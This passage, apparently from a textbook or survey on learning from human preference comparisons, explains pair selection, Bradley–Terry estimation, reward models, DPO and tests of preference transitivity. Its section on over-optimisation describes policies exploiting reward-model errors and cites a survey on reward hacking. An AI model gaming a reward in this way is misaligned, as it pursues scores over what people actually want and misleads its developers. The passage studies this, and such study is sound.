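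Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) report the largest reduction in comparisons, in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*. Their method, Swiss InfoGain, uses current ratings to score possible pairs by p(1 − p) and prioritises the highest-scoring ones. They simulated 100 items and measured the correlation between estimated and true values. Swiss InfoGain needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while Bradley–Terry with random pairs needed more than 17,500 to do better. They put the reduction at about 86 per cent.

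Better pairing probably does not account for most of the 86 per cent saving. The simulated items had a standard deviation of 200 points on the chess rating scale, where a lead of 400 points means winning about 90 per cent of the time. Two such items drawn at random have an average p(1 − p) of about 0.17. Since the maximum is 0.25, perfect pairing would make each comparison about one and a half times as informative, and so save roughly a third of the comparisons. Saving 86 per cent would require each comparison to be about seven times as informative. The rest of the saving probably comes from differences in how the methods turned answers into ratings. For example, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos fitted the Bradley–Terry baseline with only 20 small optimisation steps, which can stop well short of the best fit when comparisons are few. The annotators were all simulated, and the simulation did not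 make them careless over near-ties.

Methods that reduce the number of questions needed to rank a fixed set of items may not do the same when training a language model. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, compared random and active selection in direct preference optimization, with the model generating new answers as it trained and AI judges choosing between them. Active selection did not consistently improve how often the trained model beat its starting version, and each cycle of choosing questions and updating the model took about 20 times as long. It did help one fragile small model, Gemma-2B, avoid occasional collapses in general ability. The researchers suspect that a model's new answers are varied enough for it to learn well from random pairs. They tested models of up to seven billion parameters and only one active method, which picked prompts where the model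 was uncertain and then pairs with a large estimated gap in reward. Their result is therefore evidence against that method, but provides little evidence about selecting near-ties or selecting for information gain. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), by contrast, reports that active selection made its preference data more efficient.

A developer can also choose whom to ask. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes methods that select annotators and conversations together and let choice sharpness, η, vary between annotators. The information in a comparison is η²p(1 − p), so when annotators are equally likely to choose either response (p = 1/2), one with twice the sharpness supplies four times the information.

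### Ties, grades, best–worst choices and order

If an interface forces a choice, people must pick one even when two items seem nearly equal, and how often they pick each item shows how close the two are. A "can't tell" option lets people avoid guessing, but the developer must then either model ties or discard those responses and lose evidence that the items are close.

Strength ratings, such as "slightly better" and "much better", could distinguish a small preference for A over B from a large preference for A over C after one answer about each pair. But annotators may mean different things by "much better", which brings back part of the problem with scores. A developer can fit a separate threshold between ratings for each annotator if each one gives enough answers to estimate it.

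In a best–worst question, a person picks the best and the worst of several items. With four items, these picks settle five of the six possible pairs, because the best beats the other three and the two middle items beat the worst. Fang and colleagues call this kind of conversion into pairs rank-breaking, and note that the resulting pairs may depend on one another. Misreading the best item could produce up to three wrong pairs, so a developer who counts all five as separate answers will be too confident. Reading four long answers also takes more effort than reading two.

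The order of presentation matters most for near-ties. Suppose being on the left adds 0.3 to an answer's apparent reward. If two answers were identical, the left one would then win 57% of the time, and an answer on the right that was better by 0.2 would lose more than half the time. *Reconstruction* (2026), which uses AI judges to compare research ideas, has each judge vote on every pair in both orders. People may remember their first choice, so studies with people more often randomise the order. When each item appears on both sides, a developer can also estimate the effect of position by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry formula, like the one for home advantage in models of sport.

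### Getting people to answer as the model assumes

The wording of the question can change the answers too. Developers normally take people's way of answering as given and look for a model that fits it. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues instead tried to make people's answers fit a chosen model. They taught everyone the rewards in the delivery game, where a van crosses a grid, then tried three ways of getting people to judge clips by partial return (the rewards within the clip) or by regret (how far the driving fell short of the best possible).

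One intervention displayed each clip's partial return or regret beside it, without telling people to use the number. This was a test of principle, since a developer who could display such numbers would already know the reward. Another intervention trained people to judge by one of the two quantities, with feedback on practice pairs. The researchers then asked the partial return group which path had the highest score so far, and the regret group which path allowed the highest possible final score. Both clips in a pair started in the same place, so the path with the higher possible final score had less regret. The lightest intervention changed only the question. The researchers asked the control group "Which path do you prefer?", the partial return group "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the regret group "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

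The researchers also ran two variations. In one, people trained on the delivery game and then judged clips from a game about a spaceship. In the other, the van could enter tunnels that sent it to a random place, so good decisions could turn out badly and bad ones could turn out well. In this second variation, they replaced partial return with change in expected return, which scores a clip by its rewards and by where the van ends up, including the effects of luck. The table shows how often people's choices matched the target model.

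| Intervention | Target | People (intervention/control) | Control | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Displaying the number** | Partial return | 39/42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | Regret | 43/42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| **Training** | Partial return | 10/10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| | Regret | 10/10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| **Training, then a new game** | Partial return | 10/10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| | Regret | 10/10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
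| **Changing the question** | Partial return | 9/9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| | Regret | 9/9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| **Changing the question, with tunnels** | Change in expected return | 10/10 | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| | Regret | 10/10 | 65.9% | 61.2% |

Showing people the number and training them in the same game both worked. Changing the question moved people towards partial return but had no clear effect on how closely they followed regret, perhaps because the control groups already leaned that way. In the game with tunnels, the question meant to encourage judgement by expected return ("Which path do you prefer to start with?") instead brought answers significantly closer to regret. In the spaceship study, people trained on regret found it harder to concentrate than those trained on partial return, and the researchers suggest this is why the regret training did not carry over.

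The evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages. In every experiment except the display experiment, each group's answers came from only nine or ten people, yet the significance tests treat the answers as independent. The researchers excluded people who failed a test of the rules or ever preferred hitting a sheep. That removed 33 of 60 people from the main question experiment and 19 of 49 from the main training experiment. The training experiment lost 9 of 19 people in each of the control and partial return groups, but only 1 of 11 in the regret group. The researchers lost the record of how many people they had excluded from the display experiment.

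In most conditions, a machine that assumed the target model learned good driving more often from the influenced answers than from the control answers. The clearest exception was training people on partial return in the delivery game. They followed the model well, but the machine learned poorly, apparently because of the choice of pairs. The researchers had mostly paired random clips of equal length, and such pairs cannot determine the constant in the reward per step. Learning improved when they added 50 artificial comparisons in which one clip reached the destination early and the other did not.

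Whether such interventions improve measurement depends on what the developer wants to measure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aim to change how people express a reward without changing the reward itself. In the delivery game, they could check this against rewards they had taught, and for most groups the machine recovered those rewards better. But a person who answers "which path has the highest score so far?" is adding up points and may not prefer the path they name. After the training experiment, people taught partial return rated how often they agreed with the rule at 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for those taught regret.

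Annotators of chatbot answers haven't been taught a score to judge by. If a developer told them to judge immediate outcomes, they might favour an answer recommending a carpet cleaner that removes the stain at once but rots the fibres within a month. Their judgments would fit the model better but leave out something they care about. The researchers suggest that a developer could instead ask both kinds of question and interpret the answers to each with its own model. A person could then say that a winning lottery ticket is better than a losing one, and also that buying either was a mistake.

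## Estimating rewards from the answers

The annotators' answers form a table of wins and losses. The developer usually turns this table into rewards by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the rewards that make those answers as probable as possible.

### From counts to rewards

Suppose annotators compare each pair of carpet answers ten times. A beats B 7–3, B beats C 7–3, and A beats C 8–2. Write a, b and c for the three rewards and σ(z) for the logistic function 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), so that the Bradley–Terry probability of A beating B is σ(a − b). If the thirty judgements are independent, their joint probability, called the likelihood, is

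L = σ(a − b)⁷ σ(b − a)³ × σ(b − c)⁷ σ(c − b)³ × σ(a − c)⁸ σ(c − a)².

No formula gives the best rewards directly, so a computer improves a guess step by step. The arithmetic is easier with each item's weight, exp(reward). At the maximum of L, the number of wins the model expects for each item equals the number it actually won, which is 15 for A, 10 for B and 5 for C. Zermelo rearranged this condition into an update:

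new weight = the item's wins ÷ the sum, over its opponents, of (comparisons with that opponent ÷ the two weights added together).

The computer starts with every weight at 1. The sum for each item is then 10/2 + 10/2 = 10, so the new weights are 15/10 = 1.5 for A, 1 for B and 0.5 for C. A second round gives 1.67, 0.94 and 0.43. The computer repeats this until the ratios between the weights settle, with A's weight 2.13 times B's and C's 0.47 times B's. The rewards are the logarithms of each weight's ratio to B's, about 0.76 for A, 0 for B and −0.76 for C.

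| Pair | Observed share of wins | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| **A over B** | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| **B over C** | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| **A over C** | 0.80 | 0.82 |

Odds multiply under Bradley–Terry, so two records of 7–3 imply that A should beat C 84 per cent of the time. Annotators chose A only 80 per cent of the time, so the fitted rewards are a compromise between the three records. They still make the thirty judgements about 35 times as probable as equal rewards would.

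Thirty judgements give only rough estimates of the rewards. The gap between A and B is 0.76, with a standard error of about 0.57, and the gap between A and C is 1.51, with a standard error of about 0.62. The data are fairly good evidence that A is better than C, but weak evidence that A is better than B.

Rewards of 10.76, 10 and 9.24 would fit equally well, since only the differences between rewards matter. Statisticians therefore choose the constant added to every reward by convention. Fang and colleagues list two common choices: make the rewards sum to zero, as here, or set one item's reward to zero.

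The solution here is finite because every answer beat every other at least once, which satisfies Ford's condition. If A had won all twenty of its comparisons, its estimated reward would have been infinite. Developers can prevent this by penalising large rewards, which amounts to assuming that large gaps are unlikely. For a single pair with a record of 10–0, a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1 on the gap gives an estimate of 1.63, or an 84 per cent chance of winning. A wider prior would give a larger gap, so the estimate depends heavily on the prior, which does not come from the annotators.

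The procedure still returns three numbers when people do not answer as Bradley–Terry assumes, or when they want different things from one another, but the numbers then mean something else.

### Scoring answers that nobody has compared

The carpet example has ten judgements per pair, but developers of language models rarely have more than one. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this with a public chatbot leaderboard of 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, where each model appeared in over 26,000 comparisons on average. In a typical training set, each answer appears in only one. If a developer estimated a separate reward for each answer, every winner's estimated reward would be infinite, because it won its only comparison.

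Developers instead fit one function, the reward model, written r(x, y) for a prompt x and an answer y. It is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single score. Training minimises the average over all comparisons of

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, rejected answer)).

This loss is the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry likelihood, so the method is still maximum likelihood, with a neural network in place of a list of rewards. The loss is 0.31 if the preferred answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, 0.69 if they tie, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. Each training step pushes the preferred score up and the rejected score down in proportion to the probability the model gave to the rejected answer, which is 27, 50 and 73 per cent in these three cases. The pairs where the model disagrees most with the annotator therefore have the most influence,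 including pairs where the annotator clicked the wrong button.

The same network scores every answer, so a comparison of two answers about carpets also changes the scores of answers about shirts. The model could not score new answers without this sharing, but the sharing relies on the assumption that answers with similar features deserve similar rewards. Sun and colleagues prove that estimated differences in reward approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate, provided that the true reward varies smoothly with the network's numerical representation of an answer and that the data do not contain too many pairs in which one answer is almost certain to be preferred. Their guarantee covers a large part of the space of possible answers, but not all of it, and a reward model returns a score for any text, including text unlike anything an annotator judged.

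Annotators normally compare answers to the same prompt, so the reward model also has a free constant for every prompt. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) notes that this makes it hard for a developer to choose a threshold above which an answer is good enough to use.

Sun and colleagues suggest comparing answers to different prompts, which would fix the constants relative to one another. This improved the reward models in their simulations, especially when the answers to each prompt were close in quality. Answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, so the simulated annotators mislabelled fewer pairs. But another reward model supplied all the labels, and a person might find it much harder to say whether a good answer about carpets is better than a mediocre poem.

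Published error rates for reward models are high. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* compares about two dozen models and methods on four benchmarks. On PPE-P, which tests agreement with human preferences, they picked the preferred answer between 56.6 and 68.3 per cent of the time, where guessing would score 50. The model with the lowest score on PPE-P had the highest on Reward Bench, 93.8 per cent. Reward Bench has known data contamination, which means that some of its test material was probably in training data. Several of the models are general chatbots acting as judges, and most date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

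A score of 68 per cent is less bad than it sounds, because people choose inconsistently. If the typical gap in reward between two answers were 1, even someone who knew the true rewards would predict only 73 per cent of people's choices. A developer who sees only the percentage cannot tell how much of the shortfall comes from the model's errors and how much from people's inconsistency.

### When the right order is enough

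Sun and colleagues also question whether developers need Bradley–Terry. If a developer uses a reward model only to pick the best of several answers, the model only has to put the answers in the right order, a property they call order consistency. Squaring or stretching the scores doesn't change which answer is picked, as long as higher rewards still get higher scores. Bradley–Terry is meant to order the answers correctly and also to predict how often people will choose each one, which is harder.

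Their alternative splits each comparison into two examples, with the preferred answer labelled "won" and the other labelled "lost". An ordinary classifier learns to predict the label from the prompt and one answer, and its log-odds of "won" are the answer's score. In the carpet example, A won 15 of its 20 comparisons, so its score is log(15/5) = 1.10. B scores 0 and C scores −1.10. Bradley–Terry gave the same order with narrower gaps, at 0.76, 0 and −0.76.

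The classifier doesn't use the opponent's identity, so it can rank answers in the wrong order. Suppose A meets B ten times and wins six, while B meets C ninety times and wins 72. B has won 76 of its 100 comparisons and A only six of ten, so the classifier ranks B above A. Bradley–Terry puts A above B by 0.41, because A won six of their ten direct comparisons. Zermelo designed his model for this kind of uneven schedule. The problem largely disappears when opponents are drawn at random, as they were in most of Sun and colleagues' experiments, but it could be serious with Swiss pairing, which matches strong answers with strong opponents and so pulls every answer's share of wins towards a half.

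Sun and colleagues compared the methods in more than 12,000 runs. They used six language models, prompts from two of Anthropic's datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness, and between 5,000 and 40,000 comparisons. An existing reward model acted as the annotator, with random errors added. Each newly trained reward model then picked the best of 500 answers to each test prompt, and the researchers measured how highly the annotator model scored the chosen answers.

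The classifiers generally did better, and their lead held as the number of comparisons grew. Their performance also fell less when labels were unreliable, though Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10 per cent of the labels were wrong. Because the simulated errors followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, the model's assumption about noise was true, and the classifiers' advantage must have come from how well each method learns from limited, noisy data. The experiments used small reward models that worked from fixed representations of the text. Developers often retrain a whole language model as the reward model instead, and it is unclear whether the same ranking would hold there.

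### From rewards to a policy

The size of the gaps matters again when the developer trains a policy with a KL penalty. For each prompt, the developer looks for the policy π that maximises

average reward under π − β × KL(π, π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference policy and KL(π, π_ref) is the sum over all answers y of π(y) × log(π(y) / π_ref(y)). The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

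This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute the formula for π* into the objective. For any policy π, the objective equals β log Z − β × KL(π, π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, when π = π*.

Suppose the reference policy gives A 50 per cent of the time, B 30 per cent and C 20 per cent, and their fitted rewards are 0.76, 0 and −0.76.

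| Penalty weight β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| **1** | 73% | 21% | 6% |
| **0.25** | 97% | 3% | 0.1% |

A smaller β lets the policy concentrate on the highest-scoring answer. The free constant in a prompt's rewards doesn't affect the policy, because it multiplies Z and each answer's term by the same factor. An answer with zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability whatever its reward.

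With the classifier's scores of 1.10, 0 and −1.10 and β = 1, the policy would give A 80 per cent of the time instead of 73. In this example the developer could undo the difference by raising β to 1.45, but changing β would not work if the classifier enlarged some gaps between scores by a larger factor than others. Sun and colleagues' argument for order consistency applies to choosing the highest-scoring answer, but not to a policy that trades reward against divergence.

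A language model can produce too many answers for anyone to compute Z, so developers usually approximate the solution with reinforcement learning algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjust the policy in small steps using answers it has just generated.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids both Z and the separate reward model. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the derivation in a tutorial. Solving the formula for π* for the reward gives

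r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z is the same for both, so it cancels. Putting the difference into the reward-model loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

DPO loss = −log σ(β log(π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)) − β log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))).

The policy now takes the place of the reward model. An answer's implied reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability after training to its probability before. In the carpet example with β = 1, A rose from 50 to 73 per cent, which gives log(0.73/0.50) = 0.38, and B fell from 30 to 21 per cent, which gives −0.38. The difference is 0.76, the same as the gap fitted from the counts. Minimising the DPO loss on the original thirty comparisons, with the three probabilities free to take any value, would give the same policy as in the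 table.

DPO needs less memory because it stores no reward model, and the policy does not have to generate answers during training. But it matches the two-stage method only under conditions that often do not hold in real training.

One condition is that the comparisons cover the answers that matter. Suppose annotators compare A with B ten times, prefer A seven times, and never see C, which recommends bleach. With β = 1, the DPO loss is smallest when the policy gives A about 3.9 times as often as B. A policy that gives A 64 per cent of the time, B 16 and C 20 has about this ratio, as does one that gives A 8 per cent of the time, B 2 and C 90. The loss depends only on the ratio of A to B, so it is the same for both policies. In the two-stage method, the reward model would assign C a score, perhaps a poor guess, and the formula for π* would then determine how often the policy gives C.

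Zeng and colleagues reproduce a more extreme example from earlier work. The reference policy gives each of two answers half the time and never gives a third. The data consist of one comparison, in which the first answer beat the second. The two-stage method yields a policy that always gives the first answer, but the DPO loss is equally small for a policy that usually gives the third.

In their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) trace this to how the KL penalty is applied. In reinforcement learning, the penalty applies to the answers the policy generates at every step. The derivation of DPO assumes that the policy already has the optimal form, so nothing enforces the penalty before the policy reaches that form. They cite a theorem that methods like DPO need data covering the answers any policy might give, while methods that generate new answers during training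 need data covering only the answers of the best policy.

Unanimous comparisons cause a different problem. If A beats B every time, the DPO loss keeps falling as B's probability approaches zero, however large β is. Training a reward model also tends to push the gap between the two answers' rewards towards infinity, but a developer who trains it briefly will stop at a finite gap, and the KL penalty then limits the policy separately. A variant of DPO called identity preference optimisation replaces the logistic loss with a squared loss that is lowest at a fixed gap, so training does not push the policy beyond it.

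The practical difference between the methods is harder to judge. Zeng and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 compared answers from models trained by PPO and by DPO. The PPO answers won 42 per cent of the comparisons, the DPO answers won 30 per cent, and the rest were ties. Zeng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning appears necessary to get the most out of post-training. One dataset and one AI judge are weak evidence for such a general conclusion, but the argument about coverage gives an independent reason to expect a gap when the comparisons cover a narrow range of answers. Developers can reduce that gap by collecting comparisons of new answers as DPO training proceeds.

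### Why hard optimisation magnifies errors

An estimated reward is the true reward plus an error, so choosing answers with high estimates tends to select those with large positive errors. Suppose the true rewards of possible answers have a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds an independent error with the same standard deviation. If a developer generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest estimated reward, that estimate will be about 3.5 above average, but the answer's true reward will be only about 1.8 above average. Half of the apparent gain is error, even though the reward model's errors average zero across all answers.

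With errors of this kind, searching harder still brings some real improvement, but true reward falls when the largest errors belong to rare, bad answers. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. A model produces two ordinary answers 49 per cent of the time each, with acceptability of 0.9 and 0.6, and a third answer, with acceptability of 0.4, the other 2 per cent of the time. The estimated reward is 60 per cent acceptability and 40 per cent a spurious feature that is 1 for the rare answer and 0 for the others. The estimated rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, and the formula for π* gives the following results.

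| Penalty weight β | Share of the rare answer | Average estimated reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| **1** | 2% | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| **0.1** | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| **0.05** | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| **0.02** | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

The estimated reward rises all the way down the table, while acceptability rises and then collapses, a pattern called over-optimisation. A test of the reward model before training would probably miss the fault, because the model ranks the two ordinary answers correctly and only about 4 per cent of randomly drawn pairs contain the rare answer. Training changes which answers are common, and therefore which of the reward model's errors matter.

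Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in language models in 2023, using a large reward model in place of people so that they could observe the "true" reward. This reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy and then stalled or declined.

More comparisons make the estimates better, but they raise the achievable peak slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper limit for a simplified case in which the true rewards follow a normal distribution. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in true reward, in standard deviations, is no more than

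√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. The part with M has a simple explanation. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, the developer knows nothing about any others, and the best of 2M random draws is only about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above average. If p were 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise this limit from 3.8 to 5.2.

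To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the annotator and trained smaller models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on its choices. For each training set, they increased the number of candidate answers per prompt, up to 8,192, and recorded the highest true reward reached. For the smallest model trained on error-free labels, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peaks, while a straight line in M explained 57.1 per cent.

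The evidence for sharply diminishing returns is strong within this set-up, but the exact formula is less certain. A curve based on log M explained 99.0 per cent of the variation for the same model, and fitted slightly better than √(log M) when the labels contained errors. For the larger models, √(log M) was more clearly the better fit when the labels were error-free. The researchers increased the number of comparisons by adding prompts, 300 comparisons at a time, so the smallest training set covered just two prompts. Some of the early gain may have come more from the variety of prompts than from the number of comparisons. No people took part, and the researchers leave human preferences to future work.

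Their result also suggests that the permitted divergence K, which limits how far to train, should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as much data would justify at most about 2.3 extra units of divergence, and training further risks optimizing for errors in the estimated rewards.

Over-optimisation still occurs without a separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that DPO and related methods deteriorate in a similar way at high KL divergence. In DPO, the reward estimate that becomes inaccurate is the one implied by the policy's own probabilities. The survey also reports over-optimisation when a developer only selects among finished answers.

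*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the KL penalty limits the damage but doesn't remove the errors, because the policy still maximises the same faulty reward within a smaller region. It also notes that some recent training recipes drop the penalty. Its examples come from training on reasoning, including one where fixed rules supply the reward, so they are weak evidence that a developer could safely drop the penalty when the reward is estimated from comparisons.

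As with the Pong agent, correcting the errors requires new judgements of what the policy has learned to do. In the small example, once the rare answer makes up 23 per cent of the output, about 40 per cent of randomly drawn pairs contain it, so annotators' choices would soon show that it deserves a low score. According to the survey of reward hacking, retraining reward models on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, though each round helps less than the last.

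## Checking the answers and the model

Maximum likelihood estimation produces rewards no matter why annotators answered as they did, so a developer has to check separately whether the answers reflect the annotators' preferences and whether the model fits the answers.

### Answers with no preference behind them

People often answer questions they have no opinion about. Survey researchers call these answers non-attitudes. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that annotators give them too, and divide annotators' answers into four kinds. The examples below come from 44 cases in PRISM, a set of people's scores for chatbot responses. In each case, one annotator scored the same response more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart out of 100.

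| Kind of response | What lies behind it | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Non-attitude** | No preference; the task demands an answer | A routine reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| **Constructed preference** | A judgement made on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
| **Measurement artefact** | A confusing task or a careless reading | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
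| **Genuine preference** | A real view, though perhaps an unsettled one | A reply agreeing with a political judgement scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

The researchers counted only inconsistent scores, so the table does not show how common non-attitudes are among all responses. The labels also depended heavily on content. For example, every inconsistency over generic content was labeled a non-attitude.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests of consistency. A developer can ask about the same item on another day, reword it, change the order of presentation, or ask about different items that involve the same value. People with settled preferences should give much the same answer each time. But these tests would miss an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant "emotionally supportive", because that annotator answers consistently.

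The researchers compared the scores each annotator gave to pairs of similar items. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is. The PluriHarms analysis used seven pairs of prompts, three of which had the same meaning in different words. For those three, 16.7 per cent of annotators' ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safeguards and 0 to a reworded version.

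The less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators also rated prompts 13.19 points less harmful, on average, than the more consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves, although the paper's abstract presents them as the effect of this filtering. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the average rating by only about half that gap.

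Part of the link between consistency and severity may come from the rating scale. An annotator who rates almost everything above 90 has no room for a 15-point gap, while one who uses the middle of the scale does. Removing annotators at random would also flip some close verdicts, so inconsistency probably does not explain all of the 18.6 per cent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

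### Weak preferences and coin flips

These analyses used scores. Comparisons may be steadier, because a person in a generous mood might score two responses 20 points higher than usual and still prefer the same one. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test with real comparisons. Ten people judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, and in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons they preferred the same response as before. The figure was 74 per cent where they had first called a response "much better" and 59 per cent where they had called it "slightly better", though with so few comparisons this difference could be due to chance.

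A defender of standard practice could reply that variable answers still carry information, since a person who picks A over B in 75 per cent of contexts has a weak preference for A, which the Bradley–Terry model can measure. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences but object that such models cannot distinguish a weak preference from no preference, or from a response to irrelevant features such as wording.

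The 68 per cent agreement rate could arise in at least two ways. People might have a weak preference on every pair, choosing the response they favour with probability 0.8 each time, and so repeat their earlier choice 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent of the time. Or they might have firm preferences on 36 per cent of pairs and flip a coin on the rest. Telling these explanations apart takes several repetitions of each pair, because weak preferences would split the choices about 80–20 on every pair, while the mixture would give unanimous choices on some pairs and roughly even splits on others.

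For paired comparisons, the reply seems right about pure guessing, because Bradley–Terry then correctly gives the two answers roughly equal rewards. It is weaker when people fall back on a habit, such as picking the longer answer, because the model then learns to reward whatever the habit favors.

### What a single reward scale requires

Even steady preferences may not fit on one scale. Suppose a person prefers A to B and B to C, each at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that they also prefer A to C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires more:

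P(A over C) ≥ the larger of P(A over B) and P(B over C).

Bradley–Terry implies both conditions. If A's reward is at least B's, and B's is at least C's, the A–C gap is the sum of the A–B and B–C gaps, so it is at least as large as either. The logistic function rises with the gap, so the probability of choosing A over C is at least as high as that of choosing A over B or B over C. The same argument works for Thurstone's Case V.

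If a person prefers A to B 70 per cent of the time and B to C 70 per cent of the time, both models also imply a specific probability that the person prefers A to C.

| Condition | Required share for A over C |
|---|---|
| **Weak stochastic transitivity** | At least 50% |
| **Strong stochastic transitivity** | At least 70% |
| **Bradley–Terry** | 84% |
| **Thurstone's Case V** | 85% |

Choices can therefore be free of cycles and still fit neither model. For near-copies, such as answer A and a copy of it with a typing error, strong stochastic transitivity makes the same doubtful prediction as Bradley–Terry, that 99 in 100 annotators will prefer B to the faulty copy. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that at least half prefer B.

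### Telling a cycle from noise

A person can make a few inconsistent choices without having cyclic preferences. Three comparisons among three answers have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, so someone who chooses at random produces a cycle 25 per cent of the time. Someone who follows Bradley–Terry, with the carpet rewards of 0.76, 0 and −0.76, produces one 17 per cent of the time.

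*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) reports cycle rates of 4.7 to 15.3 per cent for three language models acting as judges. Such rates are hard to interpret without knowing how noisy each judge is and which triples the researchers counted. For example, if one answer wins both its comparisons, the remaining pair cannot complete a cycle whatever its result, and Jahan and colleagues class such triples as untestable.

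To separate cycles from noise, researchers need the same person to judge the same pairs many times. Suppose someone judges each of three pairs 20 times and picks A over B, B over C and C over A 13 times each. The closest explanation without a cycle is that this person prefers A to C by a tiny margin. Such a person would still have about a 13 per cent chance of picking C at least 13 times out of 20, so the evidence for a cycle is weak. If the counts were 65 out of 100, that chance would fall to 0.2 per cent. A likelihood-ratio test generalises this reasoning by comparing how probable the data are under the best-fitting choice probabilities, with and without requiring transitivity.

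Failing to find a cycle does not prove that there is none, as Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, points out. His test starts from the assumption that weak stochastic transitivity fails, and asks whether the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. The test statistic is

T = 2 × log(highest likelihood overall ÷ highest likelihood with intransitive preferences).

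With many judgements per pair, a developer who accepts transitivity only when T exceeds 4.23 will wrongly accept it at most about 5 per cent of the time, however many items there are.

If one person had made all thirty carpet judgements (7–3, 7–3 and 8–2), T would be 3.3, which is too low to accept transitivity. The data are still reasonably compatible with someone who is undecided between A and B, and between B and C, but prefers A to C. Twenty judgements per pair in the same proportions would give 6.6, which is high enough. The test assumes independent judgements, but a person who remembers an earlier answer may repeat it. The test also requires the same number of judgements for every pair, so it can't be used on typical training data for language models.

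### Cycles within one person

The psychologist Amos Tversky reported the classic evidence of individual cycles in 1969. He used a series of gambles in which each step slightly raised the chance of winning and slightly lowered the prize. When choosing between neighbouring gambles, some people ignored the small difference in odds and took the larger prize. When choosing between gambles at opposite ends, where the difference in odds was obvious, they took the better odds, so their choices formed a cycle. Tversky had selected participants who showed signs of this pattern in an earlier session, so his experiment could not show how common it is.

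Later analyses weakened his evidence. In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne developed a better statistical test and found that most of the apparent violations in his data could be due to chance. In 2011, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued that choices in such experiments are mostly compatible with people having a consistent ranking at any given moment, but one that changes over time.

Changes in a person's ranking can alone produce a cycle. If the ranking is ABC, BCA and CAB for a third of the time each, the person prefers A to B two thirds of the time, and likewise B to C and C to A. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes the same explanation for apparent cycles in language models' choices. No single reward scale fits such a person, but a developer who learned what makes the ranking change could fit a separate scale for each situation.

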